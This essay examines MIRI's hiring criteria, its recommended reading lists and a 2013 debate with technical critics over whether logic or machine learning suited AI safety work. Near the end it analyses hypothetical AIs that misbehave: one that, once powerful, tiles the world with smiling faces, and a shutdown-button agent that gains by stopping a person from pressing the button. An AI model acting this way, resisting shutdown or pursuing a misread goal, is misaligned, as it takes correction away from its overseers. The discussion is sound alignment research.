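Muehlhauser thought the number of people on Earth who qualified might be very close to zero, and concluded that MIRI would have to create some. Mathematical ability seemed to him even harder to change than the other traits, so he thought MIRI should start with people who had enough of it and teach them about AI risk and rationality. MIRI would then focus on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and hard-working of them, and try them out for three months.

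Under this plan, a recruit would learn mathematics before learning MIRI's framing of the problem, although MIRI had started with that framing and looked for mathematical skill because of it.

The list leaves out experience of building AI systems, but Muehlhauser may still have thought it useful. An organisation that expects almost nobody to qualify has a good reason not to add a seventh requirement. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 people a year have the necessary mathematical ability, that one in a hundred of them becomes deeply committed, and that one in five of those meets the remaining requirements. MIRI would then find one recruit a year. If it also required machine learning experience, and one candidate in ten had it, MIRI would find one recruit a decade.

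Muehlhauser's explanation of why trust mattered fits poorly with his emphasis on mathematics. He wrote that most Friendly AI work was on AI architectures, the overall designs of AI systems, rather than on "Friendliness theory." A team planning to design AI systems would presumably want someone who had designed one before. Perhaps he thought that safe design was itself a mathematical problem, as MIRI did in its research agenda two years later. Or he may have asked for the kind of talent that MIRI knew how to find and judge.

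The requirements of trust and commitment probably worked against practitioners too, because someone with skills that Google wanted was more likely to leave. One reader disagreed with Muehlhauser and thought such a departure could help, since a former colleague at Google could warn people there about dangers and tell MIRI if Google had learned something that undermined MIRI's research. Another argued that if MIRI's safety strategy depended on perfect secrecy among even half a dozen researchers, MIRI should not, by its own standards, be trying to build an AI.

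### Inventors or mathematicians

Another reader argued that if a Friendly AI was going to be a working piece of technology, MIRI needed inventors, and that there was little historical reason to look for them among mathematicians. The reader cited the Wright brothers, who needed to understand flight and earlier attempts at it, and then to improve their designs quickly, but did not need much mathematics. Their most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. The reader thought hiring accomplished mathematicians would reduce MIRI's chances.

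One commenter objected that two mathematicians, Alan Turing and John von Neumann, had invented the computer. The first reader replied that engineers had built the early machines. Tommy Flowers designed the British Colossus, and Konrad Zuse built his Z3 in Germany, probably without having heard of Turing. Another commenter noted that public-key cryptography came out of pure mathematics and warned that a team without mathematicians might miss an equally essential idea. The reply was that mathematicians publish their work, and engineers tend to hear about the results that matter to them.

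That answer works only if the mathematics already exists. A defender of MIRI pointed out that MIRI believed it did not, and believed there was too little time to wait for academics to produce it. The defender compared Friendly AI to theoretical physics, where a lack of suitable mathematics often delays better models. The critic accepted the comparison but thought the right example might be string theory, which the critic saw as a branch of mathematics without practical applications.

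A machine learning practitioner could have given MIRI something like the Wrights' wind tunnel, an easy way to find out which ideas fail. But the wind tunnel was useful because small wings behave enough like large ones. Anyone who shared Soares and Fallenstein's doubts about testing would expect less from similar tests of AI. The readers who argued about inventors in 2012 were really disagreeing about how much people can learn about strong AI systems from weak ones, and neither side had evidence that could settle it.

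### Do contests predict research?

Many readers of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* were more puzzled by the olympiad standard. The former informatics contestant had already raised the main problem with it in 2009. After starting a doctorate, this person came to think that many of the skills contests reward, on small and well-defined problems, did not carry over to broader AI research. A researcher also has to build a body of work, notice analogies between theories and guess which direction will be fruitful.

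Others made similar complaints in 2012. They said that contest problems are artificial, that IMO winners still need years of training before they can do research, and that many able people never enter because they don't know about the contests or have other things to do. One commenter had won a medal in an international science olympiad after procrastinating over the first round and handing it in unfinished, and in hindsight thought the questions were quite easy. Two of the commenter's teammates went on to study medicine, by their own account for the money. The commenter estimated that IMO medals would give MIRI fewer than 500 potential candidates a year and advised it to broaden its criteria.

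Readers also disagreed about coaching. One believed that contestants almost always needed at least a middle-class family and a relative or teacher who could spot their talent early. This reader knew two medallists, each with early tutoring and a mathematics professor for a parent. Another knew many top scorers who had trained alone or in local groups, and thought the internet was making that easier.

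Muehlhauser replied that he had written "medal-winning level", and that IMO results were not the only strong predictor of elite ability. A commenter, apparently speaking for MIRI, asked whether anyone knew of a better sign of raw mathematical talent than the IMO, the Putnam (a North American university contest) or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age.

Original research was the obvious alternative to contests and tests, but another commenter objected that young people rarely have the chance to do any, and that people on graduate admissions committees considered most of what they produce bad. When a student's project is good, it can be hard to tell how much credit belongs to the adviser who chose the problem and guided the work. Contests and tests are at least standardised and widely available.

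Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist and research associate at MIRI, appears to have made the most careful defence of selecting people by contest results. He conceded that most people at the relevant level have no medal and that some medallists are below it, but he thought contests produced far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. This is compatible with the critics' view, because the people a filter selects can be reliably good even if it misses most good candidates. That might have been an acceptable trade for a team that needed only a few members and feared hiring the wrong ones.

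Nobody in these discussions had systematic evidence about how medallists performed at research like MIRI's. They relied on personal experience, which varied. One gold medallist had not heard from a recruiter in 20 years and had barely used mathematics since university. A silver medallist from the informatics olympiad had heard from recruiters, mostly at finance firms and start-ups, throughout four years of college.

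Christiano's reply also suggests a more ordinary reason for MIRI's interest in contests, which is that it already had friends there. SPARC's organisers relied heavily on contests to select students, partly because its instructors understood the contest community and had credibility in it. In 2009, when the former informatics contestant suggested giving talks at olympiad training camps, someone replied that MIRI's contacts included alumni of the American mathematics and computing camps but, as far as the writer knew, none from other countries.

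This supports the idea that hiring reinforced an existing mix of backgrounds. But friendship can't fully explain the preference. When someone attributed it to Christiano's medal, a reply evidently from MIRI's side was "we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul", and Yudkowsky's 2009 comment supports this.

### Other motives for wanting mathematicians

One hostile commenter thought MIRI talked about elite mathematics to seem impressive, and noted that none of its core staff had any interesting accomplishments in the subject. Another warned that searching for mathematicians would make MIRI look as if it already knew the truth and only needed people to prove it.

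The criticism about accomplishments, if fair, also counts against the idea that MIRI was looking for people like its own staff. A third reader understood the plan to be one philosophically minded researcher like Yudkowsky on a team of mathematicians, and asked who would catch that researcher's mistakes. If MIRI had simply found it easiest to judge people who resembled its founder, it would have looked for more philosophers and essayists.

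The same reader worried about MIRI's demand for deep commitment. A very rational person would probably think that reducing AI risk was the best thing to work on, but would be unsure and ready to change course if new evidence appeared. By preferring the most committed candidates, MIRI risked losing some of the people most likely to question its approach. The requirement could therefore have preserved the framing for years, however that framing first arose.

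Even if MIRI's leaders meant everything they wrote, their hiring criteria don't show why MIRI employed so few machine learning practitioners. MIRI may have rejected dozens of them for knowing too little logic, or none may have applied. A list of applicants with their backgrounds and MIRI's decisions would be much better evidence, but MIRI never published one.

### "Mostly a math problem"

In early 2013 Helm, who had been answering would-be researchers, introduced a list of recommended courses by saying that he had once assumed Friendly AI was a programming problem but now considered it "mostly a math problem", because nobody had yet worked out most of the theory of how an AI should make decisions and reason about itself. MIRI was therefore not looking for great programmers, who would have nothing to implement until that theory existed.

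The argument was already familiar to LessWrong readers, one of whom had written that finding skilled programmers was trivial compared with finding people who could do AI theory, and that implementing the results would be "child's play by comparison". Helm's conclusion follows only if theorists can work out the theory before anyone builds anything.

Workshops were MIRI's main way of finding the mathematicians it wanted. Participants worked with MIRI's researchers on its open problems, so MIRI could see how they did before offering anyone a job. In Open Philanthropy's transcript *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser mentioned contacting technical people who might want to come to a workshop. He was speaking to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He also said that Christiano was still developing an idea about combining probability with mathematical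 logic, which came from the November 2012 workshop. Christiano had just given a talk on it at Harvard and was turning it into a journal article.

Karnofsky asked whether this work was likely to have a direct effect on how AI turned out, and whether MIRI's strategy targeted the right group of people. It sounded to him like MIRI had a "dual goal" of doing useful research that would also attract people. MIRI wanted mathematicians because it thought the problem was mathematical, but if he was right, the wish to attract them also influenced its research, by giving it a reason to work on problems they would enjoy.

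Workshops also determined which abilities MIRI could see. A few days of whiteboard proofs are a good test of whether someone can do logic, but a participant who was unusually good at diagnosing why a neural network had failed to train would have had no chance to show it. MIRI would have undervalued that person even if its staff had no prejudice against experiments.

### Advertisements for machine learning and engineering

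MIRI began to advertise for machine learning skills after it adopted its second research agenda in 2016. In 2017 it invited applications from software engineers who could help with machine learning projects. It also created a post called "machine learning living library", whose holder would learn the current state of the field in depth and share that knowledge with the rest of the research team.

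The timing fits the framing explanation, since MIRI changed its plans before looking for the skills to carry them out. But the living library post also suggests that the researchers felt they lacked those skills. They had written an agenda about machine learning systems and now wanted a colleague who knew the literature well enough to advise them. With such a colleague in 2013, they might have changed their plans sooner.

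In November 2018 Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, appealed for more software engineers to join a new line of research, most of which MIRI kept private. He described part of this research as a search for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and direct than the methods for training neural networks. MIRI wanted programmers, as it had in 2001, but mainly to help build an alternative to the systems that machine learning practitioners were studying.

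## What recruits were told to study

MIRI published two lists of what future researchers should learn, one shortly before it committed to mathematics and one afterwards. Only the first included a course on machine learning. Nate Soares, who wrote the second list, defended the omission at length when readers complained.

### The two lists

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (Helm, 2013) listed courses on 22 subjects at four leading universities, along with online courses and textbooks for people who studied alone. A LessWrong comment linked to the list on 15 January 2013, so Helm had published it by then. MIRI (2014) announced the list's replacement, Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, on 6 November. The guide started with a few basic subjects and then gave separate readings for each of MIRI's research topics. The table compares Helm's list with the guide as Soares first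 published it.

| Subject | Helm, January 2013 | Soares, November 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set theory | Course | Basic |
| Logic and computability | Courses | Basic |
| Probability | Three courses | Basic |
| Incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory | Three courses | Readings for particular research topics |
| Decision theory and game theory | Named in a closing line | Readings for a research topic |
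| Discrete mathematics, linear algebra, category theory | Courses | Optional |
| Type theory and topology | Absent | Optional |
| Program verification | Course | Optional |
| Functional programming | Course | Absent |
| Algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum and parallel computing | Courses | Absent |
| Cognitive science, heuristics and biases | Courses | Absent |
| Machine learning | Course | Absent |
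| Artificial intelligence | Course | Absent, then one textbook near the end |

Helm treated machine learning as another branch of theory. He placed it after three courses on probability and expected students to learn techniques such as clustering, which sorts data into groups that aren't defined in advance. He then recommended a general course on AI, but warned that the field had no general-purpose algorithms and that researchers would have to go back to mathematics. The last four subjects were incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory. Someone who finished the list might have trained a few small models for coursework, but would have spent far more time on proofs. The change between 2013 and 2014 was therefore smaller than it appears in the table, because neither list would have produced many machine learning practitioners.

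Even the programming on Helm's list was there partly for reasons a logician would give. Functional programs consist mostly of functions that do not alter anything outside themselves, which makes it easier for another program to check that they are correct. Helm hoped people would write the first self-modifying AIs this way. A reader objected that there was no real line between functional and other languages, and that a language's complexity and the quality of its type system mattered more.

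Helm also told readers, in the closing line, to look into deep learning. The same line mentions game theory, which Helm probably added later, because an early commenter had complained that it was missing. Another commenter advised people to study relevant subjects that were not on the list, so they would have different tools from other Friendly AI researchers. This was a sensible precaution in such a small field, since recruits who all learned from the same books could easily share the same blind spots.

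The new guide was much narrower. Soares replaced three of Helm's textbooks with a single one on computability and logic. He also replaced two of Helm's books on probability with two others, one of them on probabilistic graphical models, which use diagrams to show how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Machine learning researchers use these models, so his recruits would have encountered some of the same mathematics. But the guide contained nothing about training a machine learning model or working out why it had failed.

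### Soares's defence

As Soares understood it, Helm had chosen the subjects before MIRI turned to its technical questions, and had included any that seemed useful or somewhat relevant to Friendly AI. Soares wanted the guide to cover only what people needed to understand the current research. He thought Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that chooses a series of actions in an environment governed partly by chance, were useful to understand but not necessary.

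Soares was just as strict with subjects closer to MIRI's interests. When a reader suggested Judea Pearl's book on causality, Soares declined to make it a prerequisite because it was dense and a few chapters of another book covered most of the same material. He also thought a model theory textbook in the guide was harder than recruits needed. A particular dislike of machine learning was therefore probably not why he left it out.

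This part of the defence settles little by itself, because if the current research consists of logic, its prerequisites will be logic too. Soares also had to explain why the research could proceed without knowledge of current AI, and a programmer who was trying to build a general AI at home pressed him on this. The programmer argued that every real AI program uses simplifications to run on real hardware, and that a theory of safety would be useless if those simplifications broke its assumptions. Theorists who did not know the usual simplifications, the programmer argued, could not tell whether their theory would survive them.

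Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to define "Friendly" and had not begun designing a Friendly AI. It wanted a definition precise enough that someone could write a safe program for a computer with unlimited but finite power. Nobody could run such a program, but it would give later designers something to approximate. He thought people might well build a working self-modifying AI from heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, before anyone understood in theory how such a system could trust its own modifications. He doubted that it would be safe. He thought AI textbooks mostly taught heuristics for getting good behaviour out of narrow systems.

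Soares's main example was Shannon's description of ideal chess, which he and Fallenstein also used in their agenda. Soares argued that Shannon needed ingenuity and a good knowledge of computer science, but not knowledge of the game-playing heuristics of 1950 or of what the programs of the day could do. Engineers then needed another half-century and a great deal of practical knowledge to build a program that could beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Soares expected knowledge of current algorithms to become crucial to Friendly AI research eventually, but he thought the research was nowhere near that stage in 2014.

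He also pointed out that MIRI had only three full-time researchers. He knew of other approaches that made more use of existing AI, and said that MIRI's staff occasionally met Stuart Russell and Nick Hay, who were exploring some of them. He would have liked MIRI to try several approaches at once. The size of the team is a good reason for choosing only one, but it doesn't justify choosing logic over experiments.

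The programmer suggested that MIRI combine the two by working forwards from theory and backwards from AI designs that people could build, using each search to guide the other. The analogy was to a program searching for a route of k steps with b choices at every step. If the program starts from one end, it may have to examine about b^k routes. If it searches from both ends and meets in the middle, it examines about 2b^(k/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 routes instead of a million.

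Soares answered that MIRI was still looking for the target. This is a fair reply if "Friendly" had no clear meaning, because nobody can search backwards from a goal they cannot recognise. But the programmer believed people could already recognise some safe designs, such as an AI with no way to act on the outside world. Soares thought no running computer fitted that description, and cited the evolved circuit that had ended up working as a radio. They disagreed about how much anyone already knew about safety, so a better textbook on search would not have settled the matter.

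Soares conceded that knowledge of modern AI was useful even for MIRI's kind of research. He said he might add *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, to the optional readings, and the book soon appeared near the bottom of MIRI's copy of the guide.

### Formalising the wrong thing

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, agreed that there was little point in examining practical systems before knowing what to look for, but he worried that people who never looked at them might never find the right formal specification either. Shannon may not have used the heuristics of 1950, but he knew that chess has two players who take turns moving pieces on a board. Sotala doubted that Shannon would have found anything useful if he had instead looked for a formal method of winning any game, including football, tag and twenty questions.

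Sotala's other example concerned a theorem that MIRI relied on in all its research topics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences obey a few consistency rules, there is a function u that gives every outcome x a number, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher value of

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. Sotala imagined that MIRI spent years trying to define Friendliness within this framework while practical AI researchers discovered that it was a fundamentally flawed way to think about decisions, and found a better one. If MIRI's researchers did not hear about the discovery, they would keep pursuing a result that could not be useful even on an infinitely powerful computer. He did not claim that this would happen, only that something like it could.

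Soares himself thought there was a decent chance that the framework was wrong, and he put the probability that it would prove inadequate at about 15%. He was still confused about how an agent should treat tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and nobody had yet formalised what it means for an agent to accept correction. He had also found that new mathematical results often exposed hidden assumptions in arguments he had considered watertight. Theorists can discover mistakes of this kind by doing more theory, but Sotala was worried about mistakes that come to light only when somebody builds something.

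Another reader had a friend in graduate school who wrote down axioms for an idealised version of some problems in field theory, a branch of physics, and showed that the system had many useful properties. The friend's adviser then showed that only the trivial field theory satisfied the axioms. The adviser could see this without an experiment, but presumably had to know which field theories physicists cared about. The critics wanted MIRI's recruits to have roughly this kind of knowledge about AI.

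Soares agreed with Sotala that researchers needed to understand computation, logic and the foundations of computer science, and said it would be foolish to do Friendly AI theory with no knowledge of computers. But he compared modern AI to assembly language, the low-level code in which people wrote early programs, rather than to the rules of chess. Shannon could describe perfect chess play without knowing any assembly language, and Soares thought a recruit could similarly work on MIRI's problems without knowing how current systems achieved their results.

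This answers Sotala's point about the rules of the game better than his point about the theorem. If practitioners found that MIRI was using the wrong framework, somebody at MIRI would have to read their work and understand why it mattered. Not every recruit needed this skill, and a short list of prerequisites was perhaps the wrong place to ask for it. But if the guide did not ask for it and the staff had not learned it elsewhere, a team of three might have nobody who could recognize such a finding.

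### How far chess resembles Friendly AI

The analogy is right that an ideal definition is useful. Perfect chess can be defined in a few lines. Every finished game has a value for White: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of any earlier position is the highest value White can reach in one move if it is White's turn, and the lowest value Black can reach in one move if it is Black's. A perfect player always moves to the position with the best value for its own side. Anyone who understands this definition can see why a practical program must consider the opponent's replies.

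Shannon reckoned on about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black. A typical game lasts about 40 pairs, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games, far more than any computer could search. He therefore proposed to look only a few moves ahead and score the positions with a rough formula. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, used one that begins

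f = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′)

The letters stand for the numbers of White's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the marked letters stand for Black's. Further terms reward mobility and penalise weak pawns. The king is worth more than all the other pieces together, so the program will sacrifice any other pieces to avoid losing it.

These weights are heuristics that Shannon took from the experience of chess players. Soares was right that defining perfect play doesn't require them, but Shannon did use practical knowledge of the game in the paper Soares cited as an example of doing without it. According to *History of Chess Engines*, a post on a personal blog, Shannon's framework relied on approximate evaluation and selective search. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published an analysis of perfect play in 1913. This history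 supports Soares's claim that theory can usefully come first. It gives much less support to the idea that theorists can leave practice to others, because Shannon became famous in computer chess for connecting the two.

The biggest difference is that everyone already knew the rules of chess. They determine which moves are legal and who has won, so nobody had to research what a perfect player should achieve. MIRI had no such rules, and Soares said his group was still trying to work out what "Friendly" meant. Shannon's example shows what people can do once they have a precise goal, but it isn't evidence that logic is the best way to find one. One of MIRI's main topics was also how an agent should reason about a world it is part of, which chess doesn't address because the players sit outside the board.

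Mistakes also do less harm in chess. If Shannon had misjudged the value of a rook, someone could have found out by letting the program play. This difference supports Soares's argument, because he and Fallenstein thought theory mattered most where people could not safely learn from failure. But it also means chess cannot show that theory was necessary, because programmers could try bad ideas, and their eventual success owed something to both theory and decades of trial and error.

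MIRI's approach might also take too long. The programmer thought dangerous AI could be five to twenty years away. Soares's 95% interval ran from 5 to 150 years, with an average of about 50, and he agreed that MIRI should plan to succeed within 20 or 30. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper. MIRI did not yet have an ideal definition of Friendly AI, and if getting from that definition to a working system took as long as it had in chess, MIRI would miss its deadline.

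### How machine learning came back

In a later version of the guide, Soares moved AI from the optional readings to the basics and added statistics and machine learning. He recommended an online course by Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, as a practical introduction. He explained that statistics would help people contribute to MIRI's new machine learning agenda, and that knowing modern AI would help them put MIRI's theoretical work in context. His critics had made similar points in 2014. The additions are undated, but the statistics entry mentions the agenda by name, so he probably wrote it in 2016 or later.

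By then MIRI had begun to change its view of future AI systems. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 MIRI talk, opens with the claim that future general AI may plausibly have a lot in common with present-day machine learning systems. If so, a recruit who knows how current systems work already knows something about the dangerous ones. That knowledge would be much less useful if future systems were entirely different, as many people at MIRI had expected.

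A researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 later tried to reconstruct the thinking behind the original list. On this account, anyone who wants to understand something in terms of its simplest parts should probably begin with mathematics, and breadth and foundations matter most in a field that has not yet settled on its problems or methods. People who want to understand minds should also pay a little more attention to reasoning, optimisation and algorithms. The researcher counted machine learning as part of optimisation, alongside calculus and game theory. Together, these principles amounted to something like "learn all fields of math".

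This was one colleague's guess, made about four years after joining, at the reasons behind a list somebody else had written. It differs from what Soares said at the time. He had defended a short list of prerequisites for particular papers, while his colleague described a general education for people who wanted to understand minds. The difference matters because machine learning has an obvious place in that education but not among the prerequisites. The colleague also admitted to having read basically none of the recommended books, so at least one successful recruit had not followed the syllabus, and warned people not to spend two years learning mathematics and then ask MIRI for a job.

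In a March 2019 update, Soares included advice from Scott Garrabrant, who had found the introductory class in every branch of mathematics helpful and the later classes much less so. Garrabrant also told people to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is a value x for which f(x) = x. Such points matter to agent foundations because an agent that predicts its own behaviour may change what it does in response, so it needs a prediction that is still true after the change. In the same update, Soares told people with a background in computer science or software engineering that they could apply to be engineers at MIRI without knowing anything about its research.

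### Did the mathematicians choose the mathematics?

One reader of the 2014 guide asked whether a text on moral philosophy should replace any of the books. Another replied that philosophy would probably be useless, because MIRI's mission involved a lot of mathematics. A third answered that it involved a lot of mathematicians, and compared MIRI to a company full of C# programmers, who will tell you how important it is to work in C#. The second reader thought this had the cause backwards, and that MIRI had many mathematicians because it needed mathematics and so advertised for them.

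The lists mostly support the second reader, because each time MIRI decided what to work on before changing what it told recruits to learn. When it replaced Helm's list, MIRI promised to update the new guide as new lines of research emerged. In *MIRI's technical agenda*, a LessWrong post that completed a series of eight papers on the institute's research, Soares reported that he had revised the guide to match the agenda. MIRI later added statistics to the basics because of the machine learning agenda.

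A syllabus cannot show how an organisation chose its research. Soares's criterion would have produced a list full of logic whether MIRI chose logic for good reasons or because its staff were good at it. People who write such lists also tend to recommend what they know. Helm said that he and his helpers had read nearly all the textbooks on his list, and the colleague from 2015 believed that Soares had learned a lot of mathematics from many of the books on his own list.

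New staff sometimes changed the agenda as well. A MIRI representative once said that the existing work mostly required computer science with an unusually strong focus on logic, but that Patrick LaVictoire's proposal to study goal stability in a machine learning system would require more ordinary knowledge of AI. Jessica Taylor later led the 2016 programme, which Soares described as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives rather than a change of strategy. MIRI had hired Taylor, who had machine learning experience, she helped create an agenda that used it, and the syllabus followed, as one would expect if researchers' skills influence their research.

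The lists also influenced people MIRI never hired. Two readers, each about a quarter of the way through the same discrete mathematics textbook, met in the comments on the 2014 guide and arranged to study together. In May 2022, *Math Upskilling Notes* (Udell, 2022) still used the old guide as one of its sources for textbooks on set theory, linear algebra and probability, although MIRI was by then sending newcomers to other guides.

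## Recorded arguments between MIRI and its technical critics

In October 2013, three outsiders argued at length with MIRI's leaders about whether the institute was working on the right problems. All three disagreed with Yudkowsky on several points, but only one, Jacob Steinhardt, was a machine learning researcher at the time. Evidently people didn't need machine learning experience to doubt MIRI's approach, and such experience seems to have influenced the critics' facts and examples more than their positions.

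### The meeting of 27 October 2013

Karnofsky called the meeting, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser represented MIRI. Karnofsky often complained with Steinhardt and Dario Amodei about MIRI's strategy, but he admitted that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. He said he had little background in any of the relevant technical subjects. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there and had not yet moved into machine learning.

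MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, which it had edited and partly paraphrased. A separate summary (MIRI, 2014) listed 12 disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views poorly and wrote his own versions of them. The participants dropped a couple of points because they couldn't agree on the wording.

The visitors had discussed MIRI with each other beforehand, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They also came because they cared about AI risk, and machine learning researchers who thought the subject was silly would not have attended, so the meeting can't show how common any of these opinions were.

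Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation didn't seem to be handling AI safety, so MIRI's mission was to do it. Muehlhauser said MIRI turned to technical research at the start of 2013 because nobody else was going to do it, academics took more interest in it than in MIRI's work on strategy, and it attracted extremely intelligent people more easily. Steinhardt thought this was too simple. He said that people have different skills, and he wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

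Steinhardt also doubted that an AI had to be designed for safety from the start. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it, while building it in from the start would take less technical work but far more persuasion.

### What testing can guarantee

Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees to mean exactly what they said. His example was a barrel from which someone draws items at random. Suppose every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, and n draws then produce no failures. The probability that the next draw is a failure is

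1/(n + 2)

After 1,000 draws the probability is 1 in 1,002, which agrees with Yudkowsky's figure of less than one in a thousand. The formula holds only if every draw comes from the same barrel. If programmers test an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then use it in the world, they are drawing from a different barrel, and the earlier results provide little evidence about the new one.

Yudkowsky also worried about an AI that rewrites itself, because any change could permanently distort its goals. If each change had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the goals would have only about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of surviving 1,000 changes. He therefore wanted something like a proof at the core of self-modification, so that the total risk would not grow with each change.

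Yudkowsky was less attached to logic than his visitors thought. He said that logic was a bad fit for the outside world, which an AI would have to reason about with probabilities. When Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could contain a vision system that used statistical learning, Yudkowsky was basically happy with the idea, at least given how powerful such algorithms were in 2013.

Steinhardt replied that the world changes constantly, so a system that blindly repeated what had worked before would fail long before it became dangerous. He pointed out that the brain has no small central part that makes the decisions, and that it keeps working when it loses a piece. Yudkowsky answered that brains break often and that people can't edit their own code. He expected many conditions to change at once when an AI became much more intelligent than people.

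Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers combine proofs, tests and backup hardware because failure is so expensive. Steinhardt thought Mars was too easy an example. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff," he said. Everyone agreed that a general AI would be far more complicated than a Mars rover. Steinhardt saw this as a reason to rely less on formal proof, while Yudkowsky thought it called for trying harder to get strong guarantees.

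### An AI that makes people smile

Yudkowsky then gave an example of an AI whose behaviour changes as it becomes more powerful. At first it can produce smiles only by making people happy, and its programmers see 10,000 good results. Later it can make smiling faces directly, so it covers everything with them instead of making people happy.

Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought it had a very brittle model of the world. They doubted that a system so confused about happiness could become powerful. Yudkowsky said that the AI would understand the difference perfectly well and that the programmers, not the AI, had misunderstood its goal. This seems a good answer to their first objection, because an AI can know what makes people happy without wanting it.

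Yudkowsky argues that mistaken beliefs tend to correct themselves because "reality bites back". If an AI thinks that objects fall upwards, its predictions will fail, and the working parts of the system can detect the error. But if a tenth of its goals change, no failed prediction will reveal the problem to the rest of the system.

Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would misunderstand the world and fail before they threatened anyone, so safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI could work without being safe.

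Steinhardt's more interesting reply came from current research. He expected companies to look for better ways of giving AI systems goals, because complicated goals are hard to write by hand. Researchers already had software that watched an expert drive and inferred what the driver wanted. In the simplest version, the software assumes that the driver is maximising

u = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + θ₃f₃ + …

where each f measures a feature of the route, such as how smooth or slippery the road is, and each θ is a weight that the software estimates from the driver's choices.

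Yudkowsky had not heard of this approach. He asked whether the programmers had already labelled the types of road, and Steinhardt said they had. Steinhardt didn't claim that the method nearly solved the general problem. In the summary, Yudkowsky objects that it would be extremely hard to write down a set of parameters that could describe human values at all. If no setting of those parameters fits what people want, watching people for longer won't help.

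### Who could state the problems

Amodei thought MIRI should explain in plain English why its problems mattered and let academics turn them into mathematics. Yudkowsky thought he would have to solve about 80% of a problem before anyone else would take it up. Steinhardt's position is less clear in the transcript than in the summary, which places him on Amodei's side. He told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's approach would get more engagement, because a nearly solved problem offers an academic an easy paper.

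Steinhardt and Yudkowsky had also misunderstood each other about the Löbian obstacle. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky call it "not a big obstacle" several times and assumed he meant a small one that researchers would still have to overcome. Yudkowsky meant that it might never arise in a real AI. He valued the problem because it was "crisp and mathy, and people can work on it."

This fits Karnofsky's impression that MIRI's research was partly meant to attract people. Most of the people who could start work on this puzzle were mathematicians and logicians, and a puzzle that people could start on by training a model would have attracted a different group.

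The group soon had a chance to test whether academics could formalise MIRI's problems. Yudkowsky asked for a self-modifying agent that keeps its shutdown button. Steinhardt said he would be somewhat surprised if known techniques didn't already solve this, and proposed a program that reads a 0 or a 1 about every thousand instructions and stops if it reads a 1. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because it described the machine but not the preferences of the agent running on it. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that maximises utility on condition that it always stops when the signal arrives.

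That agent still has a reason to interfere. Let q be the probability that the stop signal arrives, and let u_run and u_off be the agent's utility if it keeps running or stops. Its expected utility is

(1 − q) u_run + q u_off

If u_run is larger than u_off, the agent does better by making q smaller, for example by putting a hand between a person and the button. Doing so does not break Steinhardt's rule, because the signal never arrives.

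Steinhardt agreed that the agent would do this. He thought the harder problem depended on other problems, such as how an AI should represent itself as part of the world, and he would have worked on one of those first.

This exchange gives some support to both sides. Steinhardt produced several precise versions of the problem in a few minutes, as Amodei's view would predict, but they left out what Yudkowsky considered the central difficulty. The omission probably came more from a difference in framing than from a lack of skill. The phrase "rational agent" worried Steinhardt, who thought classical decision theory was a bad framework for AI.

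### How far the objections followed training

The summary lists 12 disagreements, and the table counts how many the summary attributes to each visitor. Eight disagreements concern AI systems and how people will develop them, and four concern academics and the public. Several involve more than one visitor.

| Visitor | Position in 2013 | On AI systems (of 8) | On academics and the public (of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
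| Steinhardt | Graduate student, computer science | 7 | 2 |
| Amodei | Postdoctoral researcher, biophysics | 4 | 2 |
| Karnofsky | Co-chief executive, GiveWell | 2 | 3 |

One would expect this pattern if their training affected what they objected to. But Steinhardt wrote the first draft of the summary and may have remembered his own objections best, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

Their examples are more convincing. Steinhardt talked about driving software, debugging and program verification. Amodei argued that a crack addict's brain must differ from that of someone living a fulfilled life, and that an AI might recognise the difference. He also argued from physics against Yudkowsky's concerns about nanotechnology, citing the Landauer limit, which is the minimum heat a computer at a given temperature must give off for every bit it erases. Karnofsky talked about why brilliant academics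 so often choose their problems somewhat at random, and thought that many would do good work on Friendly AI if somebody got them interested.

Karnofsky had the least technical training, yet he made the objection one would most expect from an experimenter. He thought the hard philosophical problems would become easier once people had better AI to work with, because the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI."

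Machine learning experience made the most obvious difference when the discussion turned to neural networks. A year after the ImageNet result, Yudkowsky said that they were still around but had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". A group with several practitioners would hardly have needed the correction. The correction had little effect on the argument, however, because Yudkowsky replied that the newer networks were less mysterious than the old ones and Steinhardt agreed.

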